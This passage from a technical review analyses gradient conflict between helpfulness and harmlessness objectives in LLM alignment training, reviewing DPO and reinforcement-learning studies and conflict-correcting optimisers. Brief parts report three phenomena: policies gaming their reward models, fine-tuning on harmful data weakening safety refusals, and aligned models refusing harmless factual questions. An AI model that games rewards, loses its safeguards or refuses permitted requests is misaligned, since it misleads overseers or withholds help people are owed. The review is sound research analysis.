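Poor tuning can easily make one method look better than another when it isn't. When Xin and colleagues simulated researchers who try only three learning rates, the choice of rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as the random seed did. Published error rates for PCGrad on CelebA ranged from 8.69% to 10.01%. The original PCGrad paper reported 8.69%, against 8.95% for MGDA, a gap much smaller than that range. In Xin and colleagues' own tests, the error rates were 9.23% for scalarisation, 9.35% for PCGrad and 9.53% for MGDA.

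The two critiques disagree about how much the loss weights matter. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, although one task's loss was about ten times larger than the other's. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models on the same dataset gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. Neither group tested GradVac. In translation from English into four languages, GradVac had raised the average score from 22.48 to 23.89, while PCGrad had raised it to 22.65. Wang and colleagues had tuned GradVac's settings on that translation dataset but kept the language mixture fixed for all methods, so a better mixture might have narrowed the gap.

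### Which compromises can a weighted sum reach?

Minimising a weighted sum can miss part of the frontier. Suppose only three models are available, with losses of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). The third is Pareto optimal, but no choice of weights selects it. With weights that sum to 1, its weighted sum is always 6, while one of the other two always scores 5 or less. Weighted sums can reach the whole frontier if both losses are convex, but the losses of neural networks are not.

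In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied when minimizing weighted sums of the task losses can reach the whole Pareto frontier. They analyzed a linear network that predicts $k$ quantities through a shared layer of $q$ units. If $q$ is at least $k$, the network can fit every task as well as a separate linear model could, so the frontier is a single point and any positive weights lead to it. If $q$ is smaller, the tasks compete for capacity. For $q=1$, weighted sums reach the whole frontier if one can flip the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions so that no two are negatively correlated. If no such flips exist, weighted sums miss part of the frontier under mild assumptions. When the ideal predictions are random, such flips quickly become unlikely to exist as the number of tasks grows.

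The researchers tested this on three tasks that fail the condition, taken from a robot-arm dataset. They trained 100,000 models, each on a randomly weighted sum of the task losses, and nearly all were good at one or two tasks and poor at the rest. MGDA found balanced solutions that none of the weighted sums had reached.

With only two tasks, however, the condition always holds, because flipping one sign makes any negative correlation positive. In this linear model, every part of the frontier would therefore be reachable for two objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The proof doesn't extend to language models, which are nonlinear, but it gives little reason to expect that two objectives need a special method.

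Hu and colleagues don't dispute the experiments of Xin and colleagues, and they call for a theory that explains why weighted sums work so well in practice. One possible reason is that modern networks have far more parameters than they need. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025), which revisits the comparison, argues that limits proved for networks with too little capacity need not apply to these larger ones. It also takes loss weights from a specialised method and keeps them fixed, which avoids a compute-intensive search for good ones.

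*AutoScale* (2025) found that, across 19 sets of task weights, the better ones were associated with gradients of similar length, losses that fell at similar rates and a low condition number, which measures how unevenly the combined gradients cover different directions. Gradient cosine was one of the ten measures it examined, but not one of these three.

### Conflict without harm, and harm without conflict

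A negative cosine between two tasks' gradients is neither necessary nor sufficient for a worse final model. *ForkMerge* (2023) compared gradient cosines with negative transfer, the accuracy that a main task loses when a network also trains on a second task. The two were not strongly correlated, and the main task could lose more accuracy when the gradients agreed closely. Replacing the second task with a penalty on large weights produced a similar pattern. Such a penalty often opposes the main task's gradient but still improves results on new data because it limits overfitting.

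*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) found that multitask learning harmed performance with almost no measured gradient conflict. Its network learned to predict the hardness and electrical resistivity of alloys. The average cosine between the two tasks' gradients was −0.0002, with a spread of 0.028. As the resistivity data grew from 5,000 to 25,000 examples, the share of variation in hardness that the network explained fell from 0.87 to 0.76. The paper interprets the negative average as slight conflict, but it is too close to zero to show whether the gradients conflicted or aligned. The growing imbalance between the datasets is a more likely cause of the harm, and it could also affect an assistant trained on far more helpfulness data than harmlessness data.

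How well a gradient cosine reflects the relationship between two tasks also depends on whether the tasks share examples. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) tested this on SIDER, a dataset of drug side effects that labels every compound for every task. Gradient cosines had a correlation of 0.94 with how closely the tasks were related, but the correlation fell when the researchers split the compounds so that the tasks shared fewer of them. In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons come from separate conversations, so a negative cosine between them may mainly reflect the different prompts. Datasets such as BeaverTails, which label the same responses for both objectives, allow a cleaner comparison.

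The 2022 critiques also imply that anyone who credits a better assistant to removing gradient conflict should first compare it with models trained using a range of fixed task weights and learning rates. RLHF may still behave differently from these benchmarks. Xin and colleagues tested only supervised learning. Kurin and colleagues included reinforcement learning, but their robot tasks had fixed reward functions rather than reward models learned from noisy human preferences.

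## Do the gradients of helpfulness and harmlessness oppose each other?

In the main measurements, from 2025 and 2026, the cosine between helpfulness and harmlessness gradients ranges from −0.007 to about 0.7, so none shows strong opposition. But some of the values near zero come from training runs in which one objective clearly damaged the other, and the highest values come from prompts on which the two objectives would rarely conflict.

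### Training on one objective, then the other

Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective, then fine-tuned the resulting model on a second. They did this in both orders on four datasets. The objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, verbosity and coherence for HelpSteer2, and instruction following and honesty for UltraFeedback. They trained only the added LoRA weights.

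To find out how much of the helpfulness training survived the harmlessness training, they measured a margin on held-out pairs. The margin is $\beta$ (0.3 here) times the increase in the log-odds of the preferred response against the rejected one, relative to the original model. Helpfulness training on HH-RLHF raised the average helpfulness margin to 0.731, which corresponds to multiplying the original odds by about 11. Harmlessness training then cut the margin to 0.228, or about twice the original odds, so the model lost 69% of the margin it had gained. Accuracy in the table is the share of pairs with a positive margin, and the original model scores 50% by definition.

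| Dataset | First objective → second | Margin on first objective, before and after stage 2 | Accuracy on first objective | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful → harmless | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1% → 55.4% | −0.007 |
| HH-RLHF | Harmless → helpful | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0% → 61.4% | −0.004 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence → verbosity | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0% → 57.0% | −0.002 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity → coherence | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% | 0.000 |
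| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless → helpful | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% | −0.003 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful → harmless | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% | +0.028 |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions → honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1% → 87.8% | +0.004 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty → instructions | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% | −0.001 |

The cosines between the gradients, measured during stage 2, are all close to zero, so Bhandari and colleagues doubt that direct opposition is the main cause of the losses. They suggest indirect causes, such as drift or a much stronger training signal from one objective.

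The UltraFeedback rows weaken that inference. The cosines there did not reflect how strongly the two objectives helped each other, so they might not reflect strong opposition either. The order of the cosines may still carry some information. Across the eight runs, the cosine has a rank correlation of 0.76 with the proportional change in the first objective's margin, and the two HH-RLHF runs rank lowest on both. But its correlation with the change in accuracy is only 0.24. Each average is based on five to eight readings, so either correlation could be due to chance.

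The damage on HH-RLHF was also uneven. Bhandari and colleagues sorted the helpfulness pairs by how strongly the model favoured the better response after stage 1. Harmlessness training left the quarter with the weakest preference unchanged on average and hurt the quarter with the strongest preference most. This pattern is consistent with harmlessness training undoing part of the earlier training, though pairs selected for high scores tend to score lower when measured again anyway.

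### What each objective does to an untouched model

Bhandari and colleagues scored each stage 1 model on the objective it had not yet trained on. These results are a cleaner test of conflict, because the model had no earlier training on that objective's pairs to forget.

| Dataset | Trained on | Change in its own margin | Change in the other objective's margin | Accuracy on the other objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
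| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | +0.93 | −0.51 | 38.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | +0.73 | −0.36 | 41.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | +14.07 | +0.76 | 51.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | +0.62 | +1.32 | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions | +8.20 | +7.47 | 84.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | +5.33 | +6.15 | 85.8% |

On HH-RLHF, training on either objective lowered the other's margin by about half as much as it raised its own. Random drift wouldn't explain this, because it would make the model better on some helpfulness pairs and worse on others, leaving its accuracy near 50%. After harmlessness training, accuracy on 1,000 helpfulness pairs was 38.1%, and chance alone would rarely move it more than about 3 points from 50%.

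Label conflict can't be responsible, since Bhandari and colleagues found no pair with opposite labels in the HH-RLHF training sets and less than 1% overlap in prompts. Bai and colleagues saw the same reversal in reward models, whereas this one occurs in a policy.

These totals also reveal something about the gradients. The effect of a whole run on the other objective is the sum of the effects of its steps. If $m$ is the average helpfulness margin and $\Delta\theta_t$ is the change in the weights at step $t$, then for small steps

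$$\Delta m \approx \sum_t \nabla m(\theta_t)\cdot\Delta\theta_t$$

The harmlessness run on HH-RLHF lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.508 over about 281 steps, so the average term in the sum was about −0.0018. When harmlessness training came second, the margin fell by 0.503 over the same number of steps, so the average was almost the same. In both cases, the harmlessness updates must have opposed the helpfulness gradient more than they agreed with it, unless the steps were too large for the approximation. The researchers computed cosines from raw gradients, which the optimiser's updates needn't match. Noise and the large number of weights could also have hidden opposition of this size in those cosines.

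Drift therefore leads to opposition, so the two are not real alternatives. Suppose a model sits at the minimum of its helpfulness loss, where the gradient is zero, and harmlessness training moves it away. The helpfulness gradient is then no longer zero, and further steps in the same direction increase the helpfulness loss. The inner product of the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients is now negative, although it was zero at the first step.

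With PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, training on helpfulness alone made the model more harmless, and adding helpfulness training after harmlessness training raised the harmlessness margin further, from 14.07 to 16.93. One reason is that the preferred responses in the helpfulness data were mostly benign, so learning to favour them rarely taught the model to cause harm.

In the other direction, harmlessness training raised the average helpfulness margin from 0.62 to 1.23, but accuracy fell by about 10 points to 57.4%. This can happen if a minority of pairs gains a lot while many others fall below zero. The result looks more like a loss of helpfulness than a gain, even though this run had the most positive cosine.

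Another piece of evidence that Bhandari and colleagues offer for unrelated directions is weak because it mostly compares stage 2's changes with random numbers. They measured cosines between the stage 1 adapter's weights and the change stage 2 made to them, and all eight were between −0.007 and +0.004. LoRA normally starts with half of its matrices full of random numbers and the other half at zero. For this model's 224 pairs of matrices, the standard random starting values alone would have a length of about 48.9, and the stage 1 adapters had lengths between 48.8 and 49.4. The cosines would therefore have been near zero whatever stage 1 had learned.

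### Two rewards for the same responses

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, found much higher cosines when they trained on both objectives at once. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, for 100 steps with reinforcement learning. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and two reward models scored every response, one for usefulness and one for harmlessness. A response's advantage on each reward is its score minus the average for its group of four, apart from a common scaling factor. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

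The researchers computed a separate gradient for each reward over all of the policy's weights. When they trained on the sum of the two gradients, the cosine between them averaged 0.69 in the first third of training, 0.62 in the second and 0.52 in the last. They recorded no conflicts.

A cosine this high is possible partly because both gradients come from the same responses. Let $s_j$ be the gradient of the log-probability of response $j$, and let $A_j$ and $B_j$ be its advantages for usefulness and harmlessness. Ignoring the clipping that keeps updates small, the two gradients are $\sum_j A_j s_j$ and $\sum_j B_j s_j$. If the $s_j$ of different responses have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, nearly all the cross terms vanish, which leaves

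$$\cos\varphi \approx \frac{\sum_j A_j B_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j A_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j B_j^2}}$$

This is the correlation between the two sets of advantages, so a cosine of 0.69 means that the more helpful responses among the four were usually also the more harmless. Sampling noise doesn't shrink it towards zero as it would with separate batches, because the same random responses appear in both gradients. But for the same reason, we can infer little from it about whether learning to be helpful on one prompt makes the policy more harmful on another, which is the kind of damage Bhandari and colleagues saw on HH-RLHF.

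The prompts matter just as much. Fang and colleagues trained on about 51,000 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general, mostly benign instructions. When a prompt asks for a recipe, a clear and accurate answer is likely to score higher than a careless one on both rewards.

Suppose the two rewards' advantages had a correlation of +0.7 on benign prompts and −0.7 on dangerous ones, with the same spread on both. If a share $p$ of the prompts were dangerous, the cosine for the whole batch would be $0.7(1-2p)$. With 5% dangerous prompts it would be 0.63, and it would turn negative only if more than half of the prompts were dangerous. Training on Alpaca could therefore show strong agreement throughout even if the two rewards conflicted strongly on dangerous prompts.

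### The gain from balancing gradients that agree

Fang and colleagues' method, also called ORPG, applies conflict projection when the gradients conflict. When they agree, it shifts the update somewhat towards the shorter gradient, which the longer one would dominate in a plain sum.

For two agreeing gradients with lengths $n_1$ and $n_2$ and directions $u_1$ and $u_2$, the method first computes a more even combination, $\sqrt{n_1}\,u_1 + \sqrt{n_2}\,u_2$, and rescales it to the length of the plain sum. It then mixes the two, giving the even combination a weight of 0.25 times the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and rescales the result to the plain sum's length. If the gradients have lengths 4 and 1 and the cosine is 0.6, this weight is 0.15. The ratio between their contributions changes from 4:1 to about 3.5:1, and the update turns by roughly one degree.

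The researchers trained versions with each component removed. The table gives average scores on prompts from Alpaca, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Higher is better for both scores.

| Update rule | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| Conflict projection only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Balancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Balancing and conflict projection | 5.589 | 6.904 |

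Balancing alone produced 93% of the full method's gain over the plain sum in usefulness and 78% of its gain in harmlessness. No conflicts arose with projection alone, so it followed the same rule as the plain sum and had no effect. The small gaps between the first two rows can therefore only be variation between runs, and they are well within the spread of the three runs behind each score.

Conflicts appeared in the two versions with balancing, but only late in training. With the full method, the average cosine fell to 0.27 in the last third, and 19% of updates involved a conflict. By then, those policies were also earning higher rewards on both objectives. Training probably makes the improvements that raise both scores first, so the remaining ones more often involve a choice between them. On the Pareto frontier, no small step improves both objectives, so cosines should fall as a policy approaches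 it. Conflicts might also have appeared with the plain sum if its training had continued longer.

Such small rotations made a surprisingly large difference. They could add up over hundreds of updates, but in the example above, multiplying the weaker objective's weight by 1.13 would have had the same effect as balancing. Fang and colleagues gave both rewards equal weight throughout. Xin and colleagues' translation experiments suggest that a plain sum with well-chosen unequal weights might have done as well.

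The scores also warrant some caution because they come from the same two reward models used to train the policies. A policy can learn to score higher on a particular reward model without becoming more useful or safer, and this will happen more with a stronger optimiser. The cosines and the absence of conflicts under the plain sum don't depend on whether it happened here.

### Comparing whole training runs

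Another way to reduce the noise in single steps is to compare where training ends up. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, did this with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, then used DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF to train four versions from that starting point. One version learned to prefer the more helpful response and another the more harmless response. For the other two they swapped the labels, so one learned to prefer the less helpful response and the other the more harmful response.

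A preference vector is the difference between the final weights of two opposite versions:

$$\phi_{\text{helpful}} = \theta_{\text{helpful}} - \theta_{\text{unhelpful}}, \qquad \phi_{\text{harmless}} = \theta_{\text{harmless}} - \theta_{\text{harmful}}$$

The subtraction removes whatever DPO does to a model regardless of the labels. If swapping the labels simply reversed training, the changes produced by the correct and swapped labels would have a cosine of −1, but the measured values were between −0.47 and −0.71. If the two changes have the same length, the part they share makes up 14% to 27% of each one's squared length. Comparing two ordinary fine-tuned models would include this shared part and make helpfulness and harmlessness look more alike than they are.

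With the common part removed, the helpful and harmless vectors still had a positive cosine, averaging 0.38 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.34 for Mistral-7B. These figures are also much more reliable than those from single batches. When Liang and colleagues repeated the training with other random seeds, vectors for the same objective had cosines of about 0.98 or more with one another, so noise can have had little effect on the comparison. The method works less well with reinforcement learning. Vectors from PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, had cosines of only 0.26 and 0.21 between repeated runs for the same objective, so comparing different objectives would mean little there.

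Liang et al. and Bhandari et al. both trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. One group compared whole runs and found a cosine of 0.40, while the other compared batches and found −0.003 and 0.028. The groups started from different versions of the model and prepared the data differently, but noise in the batches probably explains much of the gap.

The positive cosine is harder to explain from the labels. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same influence on the gradient. If each pair pushed the weights in a direction unrelated to the others, the cosine between two sets of labels on the same pairs would be the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. A dataset like BeaverTails, with conflicting labels on 54% of pairs, would give about −0.08. So either the labels agree much more often in the data that Liang and colleagues used, or both objectives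 reward some general quality, such as coherent writing, that pushes the weights in the same direction on every pair.

Combining two vectors can involve trade-offs even when their cosine is positive. Adding both vectors to the smaller Llama model raised its helpfulness score from 0.25 to 1.39 and its harmlessness score from −2.27 to 3.59. But when Liang and colleagues varied the strength of each vector in smaller steps, they found mild trade-offs, and strengthening the harmlessness vector did not always make the model more helpful. The combined models also refused some harmless factual questions. GPT-4o rated each reply from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal), and the three models' average ratings were between 0.10 and 0.26.

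*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits, and found that the cosine between the helpfulness and harmlessness directions tended to be positive. But two traits can have related representations and still require opposite changes to the weights, so this result doesn't establish whether their gradients oppose each other.

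### What happens when the data turn harmful

If benign prompts explain the high cosines, harmful data should lower them. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They studied the case where a company lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may contain harmful examples. They varied the share of harmful examples and compared the gradient of the customer's data with that of a safety objective, which trains the model to respond safely to harmful prompts.

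| Share of harmful examples | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

The first column doesn't measure helpfulness in the sense of preference data, because the customer's task was an ordinary one, by default judging the sentiment of film reviews. The last column is more informative, because one objective trains the model to answer harmful prompts and the other trains it to decline them. That is about as direct a conflict as possible, yet the cosine was only −0.16.

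A cosine close to zero can accompany serious damage. Linear interpolation between the first two readings gives a cosine of about −0.008 when 10% of the examples are harmful, which is almost exactly what Bhandari and colleagues found for the most damaging run on HH-RLHF. When Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture with 10% harmful examples and no safety objective, it gave unsafe answers to 51% of harmful test prompts.

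Other studies of fine-tuning differ on how often such conflicts occur. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports negative inner products between the gradients of a user's task and a safety objective in a large share of training steps. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety when there is little conflict. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples chosen for low gradient conflict still weakened refusals, though in most cases by less.

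### Why the cosines differ so much

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared.

| Study | Directions compared | Prompts | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues, HH-RLHF | DPO gradients from separate batches | Ordinary requests for one objective, provocations for the other | −0.007 to −0.004 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | DPO gradients from separate batches | Mostly safety-related | −0.003 to 0.028 |
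| Liang and colleagues | Net effect of whole DPO runs | Mostly safety-related | 0.34 to 0.40 |
| Fang and colleagues, plain sum | Reinforcement-learning gradients from the same responses | General instructions | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Yi and colleagues | Gradients of a user's task and a safety objective | From ordinary to entirely harmful | 0.02 to −0.16 |

The baseline depends on the type of loss, because gradients in supervised fine-tuning share a common direction that DPO and reinforcement learning largely cancel. Fine-tuning on customer data is usually supervised, so the conflict that Yi and colleagues measured may be stronger than −0.16 suggests. Reinforcement learning also differs because it trains on responses from the current policy. If all four responses in a group refuse a dangerous request, there is no harmful answer to train against, so a conflict over whether to comply can't appear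 in the gradient.

The choice of weights also matters. Bhandari and colleagues measured only LoRA weights, while Fang and colleagues measured the whole network. Both reported one cosine for all the weights they measured, which can hide opposition in a small part of them. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked separately at each attention head, one of the many parallel units a model uses to relate words to one another. They compared safety gradients from harmful prompts with gradients from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so their result concerns general ability, not helpfulness.

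They scored each head by combining the cosine with a measure of how much the model's performance depended on that head. In all three models they tested, safety training on only the lowest-scoring quarter of heads preserved more general ability than training on only the highest-scoring quarter. The cosine alone did not predict the loss of general ability well, because opposition in a head that hardly affects the output does little damage.

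How much the gradients oppose each other probably depends most on the data. The evidence suggests more conflict on HH-RLHF than on PKU-SafeRLHF, even though HH-RLHF uses separate prompts for the two objectives, while in PKU-SafeRLHF both deal with risky questions. On HH-RLHF, one objective mostly rewards complying and the other mostly rewards declining, so a model that applies either lesson too widely does worse on the other objective. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the more helpful response is often harmless as well, and a general willingness to engage predicts neither label well.

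A direct test would keep the model, the loss and the responses the same for both objectives, and compute the cosine between their gradients separately for benign and dangerous prompts. It would also need a baseline, the cosine between gradients from two batches of the same objective.

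## Do optimisers that correct for conflict make better assistants?

If gradient conflict causes the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, an optimiser that removes the conflict should produce a model that is better at both. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report such gains. Their results don't establish that conflict caused the trade-off, because these optimisers also change how much weight each objective gets and how much the model's parameters change at each step.

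### What could explain a gain

We can write any update that combines two gradients as

$$d = s\left[\lambda g_1 + (1-\lambda)\, g_2\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the objectives and $s$ sets the length of the step. An optimiser that picks much the same $\lambda$ throughout training has only rebalanced the objectives, and scalarisation with that weight would do as well. If the gain comes from $s$, a different learning rate might produce it too. Conflict correction matters in its own right only if $\lambda$ has to change from step to step as the gradients change.

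A researcher could test this by recording $\lambda$ and $s$ during a run, then training a second model with $\lambda$ fixed at its average and the same step lengths. If the second model scored as well as the first, the optimiser would have contributed only a good weighting. The nearly constant weights in Xin and colleagues' translation experiments and the large share of ORPG's gain that came from balancing both suggest this result. None of the four methods below comes with this comparison, so the evidence about them is indirect.

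### Scaling the gradients to equal length

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, adapted MGDA to RLHF. Their method, GAPO, scores each response with one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and computes a separate gradient for each score. It divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$, then uses the shortest weighted average of the two results as the update. To save memory, it uses only the last layer's gradients, which *LESSER* found imperfectly reflect those of the whole network.

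With $p=1$, both gradients have length 1. The shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length is their midpoint, whatever the angle between them, so this version weights the two directions equally whether or not they conflict. With $p=2$, the update points in the same direction as PCGrad's whenever the gradients conflict. For the earlier example pair, the shorter gradient gets 6 times the weight of the longer one under plain MGDA, 4 times with $p=1$ and 2.7 times with $p=2$. The choice of $p$ therefore mainly determines how much the update favours the objective with the smaller gradient.

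An appendix to the paper gives a different final step, which applies the weights to the original losses instead of the rescaled gradients. When $p=1$, each weight is always one half, so this version would be ordinary training on an equally weighted sum of the losses.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on that dataset and on HH-RLHF. Higher is better for all scores.

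| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful | PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful | HH-RLHF, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

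Models trained on a single objective show a strong behavioural trade-off. GAPO avoids most of it, but so does plain MGDA, and any method that trains on both objectives might too. Each of these two methods computes an update meant to help both objectives, so GAPO's lead over MGDA probably comes from a better balance or a different step length.

The table has no row for a fixed weighted sum of rewards. Li and colleagues made that comparison in a separate plot, using a variant called P-GAPO. It scales each gradient to length 1, multiplies it by a weight the user chooses and adds the results. They trained both methods at the same four weightings. P-GAPO mostly did better when the weights were 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum did slightly better when they were 0.2 and 0.8. P-GAPO doesn't search for the shortest combination, so its gains can only come from rebalancing or step length.

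The models that produced these scores also provided the training rewards. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4o compare each policy with the starting model on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 adversarial ones. GAPO with $p=1$ again did well on both objectives. It was far ahead of $p=2$ in this comparison, although the two versions had almost the same average score on HH-RLHF. The paper doesn't report gradient cosines, so it isn't clear how much conflict there was to remove.

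### Favouring the objective that is furthest behind

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, tried a similar approach with DPO. Their method divides each gradient by its loss, finds the weights that give the shortest weighted average, and applies those weights to the original gradients. The ratio of the loss to the gradient's length is a rough estimate of how far an objective is from its optimum, so the method favours objectives that are further away. On a toy problem whose two losses share an optimum, it took 265 steps to reach it, against 1,201 with equal weights. Plain MGDA stalled once it had minimised one of the losses.

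Applying the weights to the original gradients removes MGDA's guarantee that a small step improves every objective. For the example pair, the update raises the first loss if the second loss is more than about 2.4 times the first. This matters little early in DPO, when every loss equals $\log 2$ and the method is identical to plain MGDA.

The researchers trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, on UltraFeedback's ratings for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Harmlessness was not among the objectives. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with the best-rated answers in the dataset. The training used no reward model, but the ratings came from GPT-4, an earlier model in the same family as GPT-4o. The table gives the overall win rate minus the loss rate, in percentage points.

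| Update rule | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| Equal weights | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| MGDA on gradients of length 1 | 14.4 | −60.1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled also beat equal weights on each of the four objectives, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested only whether differences from the untrained models were significant. On Gemma, another method's 1.5-point gain over the untrained model was not significant, so MGDA-Decoupled's 1.2-point lead over equal weights is weak evidence that it works better.

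The third row uses the same rule as GAPO with $p=1$. With four objectives, the shortest average does depend on the angles between the gradients, so this is a better test of conflict correction than GAPO's own experiment. The rule did no better than equal weights. But there may have been little conflict to correct. The researchers did not report cosines, but they note that the four objectives share most of their data and that some, such as honesty and truthfulness, may be closely related. They expect larger gains for helpfulness and harmlessness. They didn't try unequal fixed weights, which might have closed the gap.

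### Limiting the correction

Chen and colleagues applied CAGrad directly to preference pairs in a method called RACO. The user chooses weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the two objectives, and the method computes the weighted gradient $g_0 = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2$. CAGrad then finds a second mixture, with weights $p_1$ and $p_2$, that protects whichever objective would gain least. RACO limits each of these weights to the one the user chose before adding the correction:

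$$d = g_0 + c\,|g_0|\,\frac{\tilde G}{|\tilde G|}, \qquad \tilde G = \min(p_1, w_1)\, g_1 + \min(p_2, w_2)\, g_2$$

Suppose a user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, while CAGrad's correction gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Clipping lowers the correction's harmlessness weight to 0.2, so the correction now favours helpfulness by 3 to 2.

The researchers added this limit because plain CAGrad was unstable on language models. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its correction gave a large weight to the objective the user cared less about. They attribute this to noisy, high-dimensional gradients and to the unequal weights. In an ablation on summarising Reddit posts, clipping improved the validation margins for both objectives. It helped most when the weights were very unequal and made little difference when they were near 0.5. Plain CAGrad therefore did more to protect the weaker objective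 at each step but produced a worse model on both objectives, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that gradient conflict was holding training back.

A small example in the paper helps explain what clipping does. Its two objectives, weighted 0.05 and 0.95, disagree on every pair.

| Update rule | Loss 1, after 1 step | Loss 2, after 1 step | Weighted loss, after 1 step | Weighted loss, after 100 steps |
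|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| CAGrad with clipping | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Only plain CAGrad lowers both losses on the first step. The clipped correction points in nearly the same direction as the weighted gradient (cosine 0.98), so adding it mostly lengthens the step, and loss 1 rises more than it does under the weighted sum. After 100 steps, the weighted sum has the lowest weighted loss. The paper also proves that RACO approaches critical points of this same weighted loss, which is the one scalarisation minimises.

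The researchers trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails. They compared RACO with a weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, which adapts the weights during training, at the same five weightings. They report the scores only in plots, without the numbers, and describe RACO's frontiers as better overall. The scores came from BeaverTails' own reward and cost models, which the researchers did not use in training.

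GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, also compared RACO's answers with those of the two baselines. RACO's win rates ranged from 47% to 71% in the eight comparisons at equal weights, and from 53% to 77% in the eight with a helpfulness weight of 0.8. These percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts, on which chance alone can move a win rate about 11 points from 50%. By that standard, RACO clearly won two of the eight comparisons at equal weights and four of the eight at 0.8.

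The two methods weren't tuned equally. The researchers chose the correction strength $c$ separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, but report no matching search over learning rates for the weighted sum. With $c=0.8$, a correction that points the same way as $g_0$ makes the step 1.8 times as long. Adam would cancel most of a constant increase in gradient length, but a weighted-sum run with longer steps would show whether step length explains the difference in results.

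The weighting could also matter because RACO may work partly by reducing the influence of pairs with conflicting labels, and more equal weights would do the same. At the start of DPO on BeaverTails, let $A$ be the gradient from pairs on which the two labels agree and $B$ the helpfulness gradient from the rest. The full helpfulness gradient is then $A+B$, and the harmlessness gradient is $A-B$. Weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness give $A+0.6B$, and a correction towards the harmlessness gradient shrinks the share of $B$. Weights of 0.5 would remove $B$ altogether at the start of training.

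### Filtering out conflicting responses

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, removed conflicting signals before computing any gradient. The set-up is the same as ORPG's, with four responses to each prompt and a separate advantage for each reward. The hard version of the filter drops any response with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on the other. A softer version drops a response only if its advantages mostly cancel, using the ratio

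$$\frac{|A_{\text{helpful}} + A_{\text{harmless}}|}{|A_{\text{helpful}}| + |A_{\text{harmless}}|}$$

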